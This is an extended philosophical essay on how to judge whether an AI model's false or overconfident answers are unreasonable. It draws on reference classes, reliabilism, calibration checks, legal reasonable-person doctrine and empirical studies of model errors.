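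Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the problem affects every definition of probability informative enough to guide reasoning, not just the frequency definition. He thinks part of the problem disappears if every probability is conditional on something. On this view, there is one probability that Alfred didn't pay given that he is a spectator, and another given that he is a scout. The two don't conflict, just as Brussels can be both north of Paris and south of Oslo. But Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell anyone which probability to act on. Similarly, an evaluator who treats "unreasonable" as relative to a class still has to choose the class.

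Some choices of reference class are plainly bad. The Black historian John Hope Franklin was walking through the Cosmos Club in Washington, where he was a member, when a white woman handed him her coat check and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the club's attendants were Black, and few of its members were. But all the attendants wore uniforms, as Franklin pointed out to her. She grouped him by race and ignored his clothes, which were much better evidence of whether he worked there.

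### The generality problem

The theory of knowledge has a similar problem. *Reliabilism* is the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) imagine that Smith looks out of a window and correctly believes there is a maple tree near the house. The particular sequence of events in her eyes and brain that caused this belief happened only once, so it has no success rate of its own. Only a *type* of process has a success rate, and this sequence belongs to many types. Smith formed a belief by sight, judged a tree by the shape of its leaves, and identified a tree behind a solid obstruction, the window pane. Sight is fairly reliable and judging trees by leaf shape is more so, but people usually fail to identify trees behind solid obstructions. Until reliabilists specify which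 type counts, they can't use their theory to determine whether Smith's belief is justified.

Conee and Feldman set three conditions for a solution to the generality problem. It must follow a general principle, its verdicts must be plausible, and it must not bring in another theory of justification under the name of a process, for example by making "belief based on adequate evidence" one of the process types. Michael Bishop warns in *Why the Generality Problem is Everybody's Problem* (2010) that without such a principle, reliabilists can start with the verdict they want and pick a type that gives it, and evaluators of AI systems could do the same with reference classes.

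Always taking the narrowest type does not work either. In another of Conee and Feldman's examples, Smith and Jones both identify an elm from the tiny notches around the edge of a leaf. Smith knows what elm leaves look like. Jones believes that nine is the magic number for elms, so he counts the notches, divides by six and gets nine. Only an elm has exactly this look, so a type that includes only this appearance and this conclusion is perfectly reliable for both of them, even though Smith used knowledge of elm leaves and Jones used numerology.

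### A wrong dose

In an example with invented figures, a model answers 10,000 test questions. One is about the dose of a rarely used drug, and the model gives the wrong dose with a stated confidence of 90 per cent.

| Class | Questions | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Medical questions | 1,000 | 700 | 70% |
| Doses of any drug | 250 | 195 | 78% |
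| Doses of common drugs | 200 | 190 | 95% |
| Doses of rare drugs | 50 | 5 | 10% |
| This question | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model stated a dose with 90 per cent confidence and was wrong. That confidence exactly matches its record on all questions, of which it gets one in ten wrong. It is 20 percentage points too high for medical questions, and it looks indefensible for questions about rare drugs, which the model gets wrong nine times out of ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that even leading models still give confident wrong answers at significant rates, and cites a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19 per cent of medical questions.

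An evaluator with many answers can avoid part of the choice between classes. Roth and Tolbert recommend checking a model's probabilities against many classes at once. For each class S, the following should hold:

average of f(e) over S ≈ average of F(e) over S,

where f(e) is the probability the model gives in case e, and F(e) is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Here the event is that the model's answer is right. If the model claims 90 per cent confidence in every answer, it passes for all questions together but fails for medical questions and for rare drugs. The evaluator doesn't have to decide which class is the correct one, since a model with appropriate confidence would pass for every class large enough to measure.

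The method can also help when two models pass the same checks but often give very different probabilities. The cases where one model's probability is much higher than the other's form a further class, and the two models' average probabilities for that class can't both match the actual frequency. Roth and Tolbert do not claim to have solved the problem for a single case. The checks show that the model is overconfident about rare drugs, but they don't determine whether this one answer was unreasonable.

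### Features that a comparison can hold fixed

The classes in the table differ only in subject, but a comparison can match other people or systems to the model in other ways too. A factor that the comparison holds fixed can't explain why the model did worse than they did, so the comparison excuses errors caused by that factor.

Holding *information* fixed means comparing the model with others that had the same facts. If the correct dose was nowhere in the model's training text or its context, the others would not know it either, so the model's ignorance is excusable. This doesn't excuse its 90 per cent confidence, because the others could have said that they didn't know. Holding *tools* fixed excuses a model for not looking up the dose if it had no search engine, but not if it had one and didn't use it.

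Holding *ability* fixed excuses bad reasoning. Suppose the model found the right page and then confused micrograms with milligrams. Other systems that are equally poor at handling units would often make the same mistake, so the error would not look unusual. Holding *time and computing effort* fixed is easier to justify. A model that has to answer at once can't check its arithmetic, and it seems fair to compare it with people who also had to answer at once. That comparison is harder to defend if the developer could easily have let the model work for longer.

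Fixing the *domain* affects how we judge both the model's confidence and its answer. If the model is right about rare drugs only 10 per cent of the time, its confidence looks terrible. But if other systems do equally badly on rare drugs, the wrong figure itself is an ordinary mistake on a hard subject. An evaluator should therefore say whether the verdict is about the answer or the confidence.

The *date* matters because a method can stop working when the world changes. Buijsman (2023), in *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?*, mentions programs that predicted demand for products well until the Covid-19 pandemic, when people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. The programs were reliable if judged by conditions before the pandemic. Similarly, judging a language model by conditions before its knowledge cutoff excuses it for naming a mayor who lost office after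 that date. The excuse is weaker if the context gives today's date, since the model then has a reason to allow for changes.

A reference class should hold *instructions* fixed because they can force a model to make an error or keep it from expressing doubt. If the developer told the model always to give a single figure without caveats, the model should be compared with others given the same instruction, and the developer is responsible for the missing caveat.

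If a comparison holds all of these features fixed, down to the random numbers used to choose each token, the model can be compared only with an exact copy of itself. The copy gives the same wrong dose, so by this comparison the error is excusable, as any other error would be. If the model is judged by its track record instead, a class this narrow contains only one answer, and the success rate is 0 or 100 per cent. As Kevin Wallbridge points out, a belief then counts as reliably formed exactly when it is true. That makes every lucky guess reliable and every false belief unreliable, including the one the encyclopedia's reader got from a misprint.

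A comparison that holds nothing fixed compares the model with anyone who knows the answer, such as the chemist who developed the drug in question. This treats ordinary ignorance as a fault. By the same standard, someone who buys a losing lottery ticket is unreasonable for not knowing the next day's winning numbers.

### Buijsman's argument for a limited range

Buijsman offers a way between these extremes to decide which cases should count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes *global* reliability, which covers all or many uses of a process, from *local* reliability, which covers situations linked to the one in question. Buijsman argues that local reliability is what justifies beliefs, and his main examples are people who believe what an AI system tells them. In one, a user who can't see a photograph relies on a program that reports a dog in it.

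Image-recognition programs often get more than 90 per cent of their test images right. But many possible images are nonsense, such as pure static, and the programs also fail on realistic pictures. Buijsman cites an experiment by Alcorn and colleagues in which a program recognised vehicles perfectly in their usual positions but misclassified 97 per cent of the possible poses. For example, it labelled an overturned school bus a snowplough. If justification required reliability over all possible images, nobody could get a justified belief from such a program. Buijsman thinks people clearly can, because the programs work well on the kinds of image people use them for. He concludes that justification must require reliability over a smaller range of cases.

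A critic might prefer to keep the full range and describe the process more narrowly, for example as "believing this program about upright vehicles". Buijsman replies that the user does the same thing in every case, reading the output and believing it. Most theories of how to classify processes go by what happens in the believer's mind, so they would group all these cases together. If we instead let any fact that predicts success narrow the type, the narrowing doesn't stop. For example, adding two numbers rarely gives their product, but the success rate rises as the numbers allowed get smaller, and it reaches 100% when only 2 × 2 is left. Dutant and Olsson (2013) argued in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that such a rule ends with some types containing only true beliefs and others only false ones.

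Buijsman limits the range of relevant cases by content and by input. If a program says there is a hammer in a picture, the relevant cases are those in which it says "hammer" or should have reported one. Of these, he keeps the cases with input similar to the actual one, allowing for plausible changes such as different lighting. The program's reliability within this range must not be accidental, and training on similar cases normally ensures this for an AI system. One program that classified faces by gender was about 99 per cent accurate for white men but 65.3 per cent accurate for the group it handled worst. On Buijsman's account, a user can be justified in believing its answer about a white man's face and unjustified in believing its answer about someone in that other group.

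In the dose example, limiting the range by content leaves the 250 questions about doses, and the model gets 78 per cent of them right. Whether to narrow the range further depends on what makes two questions similar. If wording matters, the common drugs stay in the range, because changing a drug's name hardly changes the wording, and the figure remains 78 per cent. If it matters how rarely doctors use the drug, only 50 questions are left and the figure is 10 per cent. A nurse deciding whether to believe the model would want the second figure.

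A good reason for counting rarity is that few documents mention a rare drug, so the model had little to learn from. An evaluator can find this out before marking any answers, and it fits Buijsman's requirement that reliability come from training. But it adds a principle about learning to his account, because similarity between inputs alone would not pick out the rare drugs. Rarity also predicts errors, but that is a weaker reason for counting it, because Buijsman says the choice of range must not depend on how reliable the process turns out to be. Otherwise, the range could shrink to the single problem 2 × 2.

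So far, this argument is about the nurse's belief and not the model's. Extending it to the model requires care, as an example from Buijsman shows. Athena has long experience of recognising barns but is now in an area full of barn façades. If the area is large and varied enough, Buijsman says, her method is unreliable there and her beliefs are unjustified. But he adds that she may not be to blame, since trusting her experience might be the only rational thing for her to do. Similarly, a model could use a method that works on nearly everything in its training and have no sign that rare drugs are different. Its belief about the dose would then be unjustified on Buijsman's account, but it would be unfair to criticise the model for it.

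### Choosing features to suit the purpose

The philosopher Mark Heller proposed that the context in which someone calls a process reliable determines which type of process they mean. Conee and Feldman object that people who say that someone knows something often have no process in mind, or have the wrong one. For example, Jones sees Smith identify a bird after a brief glimpse in poor light and thinks Smith's belief is unjustified, but Smith recognised the bird's song. This is a good objection to a general theory of justification, but it is less of a problem for evaluators, who can find out how a system reached its answer and state their purpose before they choose a class. Committing in advance also makes it harder to choose a class because of the verdict it gives.

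A hospital deciding whether to *trust* a model should fix the conditions in which its staff will use it, including the domain, the date, the tools and the instructions. It should make no allowance for limited ability or missing information, because a wrong dose is equally harmful whatever caused it. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, takes a similar view, based on the engineering of ordinary software. In the simplest case,

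probability of failure = Σ O(x) · P(x),

where P(x) is the probability that a user makes request x, and O(x) is 1 if the system fails on that request and 0 if it succeeds. For a user whose questions resemble the whole invented test, the probability of failure is 10 per cent. Suppose that a pharmacist asks only about doses, half of them for rare drugs and half for common ones. The same model fails her with probability 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The gap widens if she needs several right answers in a row. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) measures reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without failure. For five independent questions, this is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, for the first user and 0.525⁵, or about 4 per cent, for the pharmacist. How much failure is tolerable is a further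 question, and Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that it can't be answered without considering the ethical stakes.

*Blame* requires more allowances. It is unfair to blame anyone for failing to use information, tools or time that they could not have had, and courts make some allowances like this, such as for a defendant's blindness. The comparison should therefore hold fixed what was available to the model, but not what the model did with it. A proposed standard for "negligent falsehoods" likewise depends on whether an AI system could feasibly have recognised that its statement was too likely to be false. Ability is the hardest feature to decide on, because allowing for it fully would excuse any bad reasoner and ignoring it would require models to do what they cannot. The model may also be the wrong thing to blame. If its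 developer saw the 10 per cent score on rare drugs and released it for hospital use anyway, the useful comparison is with what other developers would have done.

To *diagnose* a fault, an evaluator should change one feature, hold everything else fixed, and ask the question again. If the model gives the right dose once it has a search engine, it probably lacked information. If it fails even with the right page but succeeds when given more time to reason, the problem was effort. Conee and Feldman note that the value of an explanation depends on its use, and a narrow explanation is often the most useful for a repair.

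A diagnosis is little help in deciding whether to trust the system. Zhao distinguishes testing that looks for faults, which favours difficult and suspicious cases, from testing that estimates how often a system will fail in use. He cites a study of nine large IBM software products in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once every 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year, while removing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent 0.2.

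A reference class used to *describe a mind*, or whatever a language model has in place of one, should fix the information and let the domain vary. It should not fix ability, because the aim is to describe how well the system handles its information. Jones the numerologist does as well as an expert on elm leaves, and the difference appears only when he has to identify other trees. Similarly, two models might both give the wrong dose with 90 per cent confidence. If one claims 90 per cent confidence on every subject, its confidence doesn't depend on what it knows. If the other is usually hesitant about rare drugs and confident about common ones, it has made an isolated mistake.

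## Informed humans as the standard

Under the most familiar standard, a model's false belief is unreasonable if an informed human in the model's position would not hold it. Being in the model's position means getting the same question on the same date, with the same documents and tools. "Informed" must mean having the background knowledge that the subject calls for, without knowing the answer to this particular question. If it meant knowing the answer, every false belief would be unreasonable, because nobody who knows the right answer believes the wrong one.

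### The average person, the reasonable person and the expert

The standard can refer to at least three kinds of people. The *average person* believes what people in general believe, which can be measured with a survey. The *reasonable person* is an imaginary figure who takes as much care as the situation requires. The *domain expert* has training in the subject.

Suppose a parent asks a chatbot how to stop a child's nosebleed, and it wrongly replies, with complete confidence, that the child should tilt her head back. She should lean forward while someone pinches the soft part of her nose, because tilting her head back lets blood run down her throat. Many people learned the wrong advice as children and have never doubted it. If a survey found that most people would confidently give the same answer, the chatbot would have done no worse than the average person.

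On the second reading, the belief is excusable because a reasonable person might have learned the same myth. But she would know she has no medical training, and with a worried parent waiting, she would look the answer up or admit she wasn't sure. The chatbot's confidence is therefore unreasonable on this reading. On the third reading, both the belief and the confidence are unreasonable, because a nurse would have known the right answer.

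The first reading is the easiest to apply, but it excuses any mistake that is common enough. The third can be too demanding for a system that answers questions on every subject, since no human is an expert in all of them. Lawyers have worked on the second for nearly two centuries.

### The reasonable person in law

In the classic case, from Shropshire in 1835, a man called Menlove had a haystack near the edge of his land, not far from two cottages belonging to his neighbour Vaughan. Badly stacked hay ferments, heats up and can catch fire by itself. People disagreed about how likely this was, but Menlove received repeated warnings over five weeks. His stock was insured, and when someone advised him to take the stack down, he said that "he would chance it". He made a chimney through the hay, which may have made things worse. The stack burst into flames, and the fire spread through his barn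 and stables to the cottages and destroyed them.

In *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the trial judge told the jury that Menlove had to show the caution of a prudent man, and the jury found against him. His lawyer asked for a new trial, arguing that the jury should have decided only whether Menlove had acted honestly and to the best of his own judgement, and that if he had, he should not be liable for the misfortune of not being very intelligent. Chief Justice Tindal refused. He said that a rule based on each person's own judgement would be "as variable as the length of the foot of each individual", which would amount to no rule at all, whereas juries had always been able to decide whether someone had been as careful as a prudent man.

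Menlove may not have been honestly doing his best. One of the other judges thought he had been counting on his insurance, and by ignoring five weeks of warnings he also ignored evidence. The rule in this case matters more for a person who has the same information as everyone else and honestly fails to see what follows from it. That person is still negligent under the rule.

The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, in *Torts—Trespass and Negligence* (1881), defended the rule on the grounds that a court can't measure a person's powers and limitations precisely, and that people who live together need a common standard of conduct. He wrote that a man born hasty and awkward hurts his neighbours as much as a careless man does, so they require him to meet their standard, even though Heaven may allow for his defects.

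Holmes's first reason is weaker for language models than for people, because an evaluator can ask a model thousands of questions and learn a good deal about what it can and can't do. His second reason is at least as strong for models, and it supports making no allowance for limited ability when a hospital decides whether to trust a model.

The reasonable person differs from the average person. *Position* (Rane, 2024), which proposes holding AI systems to the reasonable person standard, gives the example that the average driver may occasionally text while driving, but a reasonable one would not. Holmes complicates this distinction by calling his imaginary figure "the ideal average prudent man". The phrase makes sense if the man has average intelligence but takes ideal care. On this reading, a survey can show what people of ordinary intelligence know, but not what they ought to check.

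Courts make some allowances. The American Law Institute's 1934 restatement of the law, which Rane quotes, exempted children and insane people from the standard. Holmes explained that a defect counts only if it is distinct and everyone can recognise that it makes certain precautions impossible, so being a little slower or clumsier than other people is no excuse. A blind man doesn't have to see, but he must take his blindness into account when deciding what to do.

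A model's knowledge cutoff is like blindness, a definite limit that anyone can recognise. But a model that describes the present as though nothing could have changed since its training is like a blind man who walks down a road as though he could see it. A general weakness in reasoning is more like Menlove's poor judgment, so the legal analogy doesn't support excusing it.

Courts also adjust the comparison for expertise, so they compare a surgeon with other surgeons rather than with a careful member of the public. Similarly, the US Supreme Court said in *Graham v. Connor* (1989) that judges should assess police officers from the perspective of a reasonable officer on the scene, without hindsight. Hindsight can also bias anyone marking a model's answers, because a mistake looks more obvious to someone who has seen the correct answer.

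In professional cases, experts may disagree. In *Bolam* (1957), an English patient suffered fractures during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had not given him a muscle relaxant. Doctors at the time were divided over whether to use relaxants. The judge told the jury that a doctor was not negligent if he followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted, even if others disagreed, and the jury found for the defence. Forty years later, in *Bolitho*, the House of Lords added that the experts' opinion must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore find a whole group of experts unreasonable, which would be impossible under a standard that only counted their opinions.

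Whether to compare a system with laypeople or experts should depend on its role. If a hospital uses a model to recommend doses, the fair comparison is with pharmacists and doctors. If a model is chatting about history with a user who has no decision to make, a careful and well-read layperson is a good enough standard. General chatbots are harder to judge because they take on both roles, sometimes in the same conversation.

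### How many informed people must agree

Negligence cases are mostly about conduct, but courts also judge beliefs, especially in disputes over contracts. Rane describes a case from 1907 in which an employee called Embry told the president of his company that he would leave unless it renewed his contract. The president told him to go ahead and not to worry. Embry stayed and the company later dismissed him. The president said he had never meant to renew the contract, but the court held that a reasonable person would have understood his words as a renewal. If the president was telling the truth, Embry's belief about his intentions was false but reasonable.

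In *Leonard v. Pepsico* (2000), a man claimed that a Pepsi commercial had offered a Harrier jet in return for reward points. The court ruled against him, holding that nobody could reasonably have thought so. In a case from 1864, two parties had agreed on a shipment of cotton by a ship called *Peerless*, but two ships had that name, and each party said it had meant a different one. The court found both readings equally reasonable, so it would not enforce the contract. At least one party must have been wrong about what the other meant, but neither was unreasonable.

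These cases raise a problem for the rule that a belief is unreasonable if *most* informed people would not hold it. Let *h* be the share of informed people who would believe a claim if they had the same material as the model. The rule then says that a false belief is unreasonable when

h < 0.5.

Suppose a scan shows something harmless, which 60 per cent of radiologists would recognise and 40 per cent would mistake for a tumour. By this rule, a model that reports a tumour would be unreasonable, and so would those 40 per cent. The judge in *Bolam* would not have accepted that. A lower threshold, such as 0.1, avoids the problem, but the idea of reasonableness gives no reason to prefer 0.1 to 0.05 or 0.2.

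Rane finds the same difficulty in *Muscarello v. United States* (1998), in which the Supreme Court had to decide whether a person who keeps a gun in a car "carries" it. The majority thought so, and pointed to a newspaper search in which about a third of the uses of "carry" supported their reading. Justice Ginsburg replied that the other two-thirds presumably did not. Rane asks whether a reading could be reasonable if only one person in a hundred would adopt it, and whether AI systems should face a stricter test than people do.

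American judges have resisted putting a number on a related standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), a trial judge told a jury that this standard was about seven and a half on a scale from zero to ten. The Nevada Supreme Court reversed the conviction because it considered reasonable doubt qualitative and thought numbers would only confuse the matter. Evaluators of AI systems practically need numbers when they have thousands of answers to mark, but they can report *h* as well as a verdict. They also need enough experts. If 2 experts out of 20 share the model's belief, the best estimate of *h* is 0.1, but a 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.32, so a panel of that size is too small to show whether the belief is a fringe opinion or a respectable minority view.

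### Rane's case for applying the standard to AI

Society has expectations of a nurse who diagnoses sepsis or an official who decides on state benefits. Rane argues that an AI system that takes over part of their work should meet at least the same expectations, and stricter ones where it affects someone's liberty, as in policing. She treats intelligence and reasonableness as separate qualities, so a person can have one without the other. AI researchers have concentrated on intelligence.

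She also argues that a record of erratic behaviour doesn't excuse a system or the people responsible for it. She illustrates this with a 1949 case in which a company had a young man clean coin-operated machines with gasoline in a room with a lit heater. A rat soaked in gasoline ran out of a machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back in, and the machine exploded. The court held the company liable even though nobody could have foreseen the rat, because an explosion was the kind of accident that gasoline near a flame was likely to cause. By the same reasoning, a developer who knows that its model sometimes invents facts can't escape responsibility by arguing that nobody could have predicted a particular invented fact.

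Developers usually report how many of a model's answers are wrong. Rane thinks they should also study what kinds of mistakes the model makes, and whether a person could understand them, work around them and limit the damage. She mentions two lawyers whom a judge in Manhattan fined for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had made up. A human assistant might well misstate what a case decided, and a lawyer would know to check for that, but few lawyers would expect an assistant to invent the case. Rane connects this with a test in American product law, under which a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

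The kind of mistake a system makes can matter even when the error rate stays the same. Suppose two systems each give 100 wrong answers out of 1,000. The first makes mistakes that the staff know from human colleagues, and they catch 90 of them. The second makes mistakes that nobody thinks to look for, and the staff catch 40. They therefore miss 10 wrong answers from the first system and 60 from the second.

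When informed people make the same errors as a model, those errors are easier to excuse but can also be harder to catch. A nurse who believes a common myth will not correct a model that repeats it, whereas everyone will notice if a model recommends a dose of forty litres. A hospital should therefore find out which errors its staff catch, rather than assume that strange errors are the dangerous ones.

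### Whether models make human mistakes

Early evidence suggested that models often make the mistakes people make. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) contains 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a misconception. One question was what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, and a model answered that you might get arthritis. The best model truthfully answered 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for humans, and larger models generally did worse than smaller ones. Models learn such falsehoods from human text.

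These results can't show how common human-like errors are, because Lin and colleagues chose subjects where people hold myths. More than half of the questions also came from a set that they had filtered to remove those their main test model consistently answered correctly. The people who answered the questions were almost always truthful and made most of the errors less often than the models did, so even a model that repeated a popular myth did badly compared with them.

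According to The Decoder, a technology news site, researchers at University College London gave seven models tests that psychologists use to reveal biases in human thinking. GPT-4, which did best, gave a correct answer with a correct explanation 69.2 per cent of the time. Its answers were human-like, whether right or wrong, 73.3 per cent of the time. Most of the models' wrong answers came from inconsistent logic or calculation mistakes, not from the biases the tests were designed to reveal.

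Such tests can understate or overstate a model's reasoning ability. A model may fail a puzzle because of its wording, even though it can do the reasoning. It may also pass because the puzzle and its solution appear many times in its training text, as is likely for a famous one such as the Linda task. A fair comparison uses new problems and checks that the format doesn't disadvantage either the model or the humans.

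Zhou and colleagues published the best-known comparison of what models and people find difficult, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, in *Nature* in 2024. They tested several families of models on addition, anagrams, geography, science questions and the reorganisation of information, and compared the results with how hard people find the questions. Models mostly did worse on the questions people found harder. But even the largest models were not reliably right at any level of difficulty, including the easiest. Older models often avoided answering, while newer ones more often gave wrong answers that looked sensible. People who checked the answers to difficult questions often accepted wrong ones.

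All the models in these studies are several generations old, so the figures are weak evidence of how often current systems make mistakes. Later work has focused more on whether similar answers come from similar judgements. In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs* (2025), Loru and colleagues had six models and a group of non-experts assess the reliability of news outlets by the same procedure. The models' ratings largely agreed with those of professional raters, but the models and the people used different criteria, and the models seemed to rely more on associations between words. Zheng and colleagues found a similar mismatch in 2026 when they tested models with Moore's paradox. The models ranked the sentences as people do but often failed to apply the rule consistently.

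Agreement with people on ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence of agreement on unusual ones. If a hospital finds that a model matches its doctors on common cases, it still can't assume that the model's mistakes on rare cases will be ones the doctors would make.

### The objection that humans and models judge differently

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that language models resemble human judgement only on the surface. They divide human judgement into seven stages and hold that language models do something fundamentally different at each one.

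| Fault line | People | Language models, on this account |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Start from perception and social contact | Start from text |
| Parsing | See objects, people and intentions | Cut text into tokens |
| Experience | Draw on memories and a sense of how things behave | Draw on statistical associations |
| Motivation | Have goals and emotions | Have no aims of their own |
| Causality | Reason about causes | Rely on correlations |
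| Metacognition | Notice doubt and can withhold judgement | Always have to produce an output |
| Value | Care about the consequences of being wrong | Risk nothing by being wrong |

Some of their examples are mistakes that a person would be very unlikely to make. A model that has only a transcript may take "say that again and see what happens" for a neutral remark, although anyone in the room would hear the threat. They accept that models have become better at recognising sarcasm and emotion in text, but cite a review that found models still unreliable when a conversation is indirect or depends on cultural knowledge. Software may also split "therapist" into "the" and "rapist", which they think can lead a model to errors that no human would make at this stage.

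Quattrociocchi and colleagues hold that a model doesn't form beliefs at all. If they are right, the informed-human standard has a serious problem, because it compares a model with a believer in the same position. They use the word *Epistemia* for a condition in which plausible-sounding answers take the place of evaluating claims. They say it persists even when the answers are accurate, so on their view a model would deserve no credit for matching informed people.

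One reply is that the legal standard has always concerned conduct rather than what happens inside a person. Holmes insisted that the law's standards are external, whatever is going on in people's consciences. The court in Embry's case likewise went by the president's words and not his private intentions. A hospital can compare a model's wrong dose with a nurse's in the same way, without a theory of how either arrived at it. This reply works well for deciding whether to use a system. It works less well for judging a belief, because two believers can reach the same answer on very different grounds, as the elm expert and the numerologist did.

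Some of the fault lines are also less clear than the table suggests. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack metacognition entirely and that a model's "I'm not sure" is only a phrase. But Smolin and Wilder found that the probabilities stated by the best models predicted most of what could be predicted about their decisions. A model's expressions of doubt can therefore carry information about how it will act, though this doesn't show that it feels doubt. A model that has to produce an output can still decline to answer, since "I don't know" is also an output. And splitting a word into tokens need not make a model misunderstand it, because the model then processes the pieces together with the words around them.

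Cabitza and Colombo (2026), in *Beyond Epistemia*, make a different objection, that Quattrociocchi and colleagues compare humans and language models unfairly. The human in the comparison has a body, a history, colleagues and institutions, while the model has been stripped of its search tools, its instructions, the people who check its answers and the organisation that decides how to use it. Cabitza and Colombo agree that people may mistake fluent text for knowledge, and that a language model doesn't understand or take responsibility for what it writes. But they argue that much of the difference between the human and the model comes from this setup.

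They add that the description of the human is too flattering. People often infer causes from correlations, misread social situations, express too much confidence and fail to suspend judgement when they should. Human knowledge is reliable largely because people use written records, repeated experiments, hostile reviewers and formal checks to catch these errors, and an isolated person has none of these aids.

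Cabitza and Colombo illustrate the point with two clinicians who use the same language model. One asks it questions directly. The other uses it through a system that finds the relevant passages of an accredited guideline, shows them separately from the model's summary and displays any conflicts between sources. She must verify and sign each claim before it enters the patient's record. The second arrangement is far better at catching errors and makes clear who is responsible for them.

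Quattrociocchi and colleagues regard search tools and similar additions as partial remedies that can make the problem worse by making the answers more persuasive. Cabitza and Colombo reply that this conclusion depends on assuming that knowledge must be located inside the model. They compare the model to a pen, whose movements are necessary for writing a legal argument but don't show whether the argument is sound.

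Under the informed-human standard, the human and the model should have comparable support from other people as well as comparable tools. For example, an evaluator should compare a doctor who has guidelines and colleagues with a model that has the same guidelines and someone to review its work. This doesn't fully answer Cabitza and Colombo, who want to assess the whole practice that the model is part of and don't think the model itself has beliefs that could be reasonable or unreasonable.

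### Errors that reasons do not explain

A model can write a competent essay on tax law and then fail at something a child could do. In *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI*, Browning and Theunissen (2026) compare this puzzle with one that social scientists have long faced when studying other cultures. An outsider who sees strange behaviour has to decide whether it makes sense in its own setting, is irrational, or can't properly be called either rational or irrational. Browning and Theunissen recommend the pragmatic and pluralist approaches that social scientists have developed for these decisions, which they think can help show when it is right to call a model's behaviour irrational and when a non-rational explanation is better.

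In 1937, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard reported that when an old granary collapsed on people sitting in its shade, the Azande of central Africa blamed witchcraft. They knew that termites had eaten through the supports, but they used witchcraft to explain why the granary fell when those particular people were underneath. An observer who assumed the Azande didn't know about the termites would have misunderstood the belief before asking whether it was reasonable. The cultural clause in the definition of delusion guards against a similar mistake.

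An interpreter can try too hard to find sense in a belief. Many philosophers recommend a *principle of charity*, which tells an interpreter to assume that people are mostly right and mostly reasonable. Someone who applies it without limit will never find anyone irrational, because with enough ingenuity they can make almost any remark fit some reasonable point of view. When a language model makes an error that had no reasoning behind it, an interpreter may be tempted to invent some.

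Language models have often miscounted the letters in ordinary words, and a non-rational explanation of these mistakes seems better than a rational one. A model receives a word as one or more tokens rather than as a row of letters, so it has to rely on what it has learned about how those tokens are spelled. The mistake comes from how the model receives text rather than from a bad reason for its answer, much like a colour-blind person's confusion of red and green. The answer still looks absurd by the informed-human standard, because no informed human would miscount the letters in a short word.

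Holmes's treatment of blindness also helps here. The model's inability to see letters directly is a distinct limit that may excuse the wrong count. It doesn't excuse certainty if the model has information about the limit and could spell the word out letter by letter or use a program to count. In such cases, an evaluator can attribute the false answer to how the system works and record the unwarranted confidence as a fault.

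An explanation of this kind has to make predictions that can be tested. If token boundaries cause the error, the model should do better when the user puts spaces between the letters, and worse on words whose spelling it has rarely encountered. If giving the model better reasons fixes the mistake and changing the spacing doesn't, the error was probably one of reasoning. Without such a test, "it's just how the system works" would excuse every error, since every error has some cause in the system.

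### Whose idea of reasonable

Informed people in different places may disagree about what is reasonable. Rane mentions AI systems that search drone footage of African national parks for poachers. Farmers along the edges of these parks often have to shoot predators that attack their livestock. A system built in an American laboratory is unlikely to distinguish such a farmer from a poacher, and its developers might not see the need. People who live near the parks would find this mistake much less excusable. In this case, the system should be compared with people who know the local conditions, and Rane recommends involving them during development.

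Ideas of what is reasonable also change. Rane points out that a century or two ago, many people would have thought it unreasonable for a woman to be a lawyer. She considers it a strength of the legal system that such judgements can be revised, since each side can challenge the other's idea of reasonable conduct. For the same reason, an evaluator who uses a panel should publish the panel's reasons along with its verdicts. If the panel only votes, it will pass on its members' prejudices, and outsiders won't be able to object to particular steps in their reasoning.

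### Subjects on which models outperform people

Comparing an AI system's beliefs with those of informed humans works only if those humans are good judges of the subject. In March 2016, the program AlphaGo played the champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Expert commentators suspected that its 37th move in the second game was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game, and players came to admire the move. If the program's choice had expressed a belief that the move was good, almost no informed human would have shared that belief at the time, so it would have failed the test even though it was better than theirs.

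Rane accepts that reasonableness is the wrong goal for systems that are valuable because they find what people would not, and gives Go and the prediction of protein structures as examples. She limits this exception to systems that stay within such a task, and wants any system that deals with the public to meet at least the human standard. This line was easier to draw when only specialised programs surpassed experts. Leading language models now match or exceed human performance on tests of graduate-level science and advanced mathematics, and they also talk to the public.

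Judges who are less informed than the model may reject a true belief because it is unfamiliar, as the Go commentators nearly did. They may also accept a false belief because they can't find the error, as the people checking difficult answers did in Zhou and colleagues' study. In the second case, an informed human in the model's position would have made the same mistake, so this standard would count the error as reasonable even though the model may have been able to avoid it.

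Informed humans can sometimes still serve as the standard on subjects where models are ahead of them, if we ask what they would believe after checking an answer instead of what they would have thought unaided. A mathematician who could never have found a proof may still be able to follow it line by line, and a biologist can compare a predicted protein structure with a laboratory measurement. This works only where checking an answer is easier than finding it, so it helps little with a long-range economic forecast or a diagnosis that no later test will confirm.

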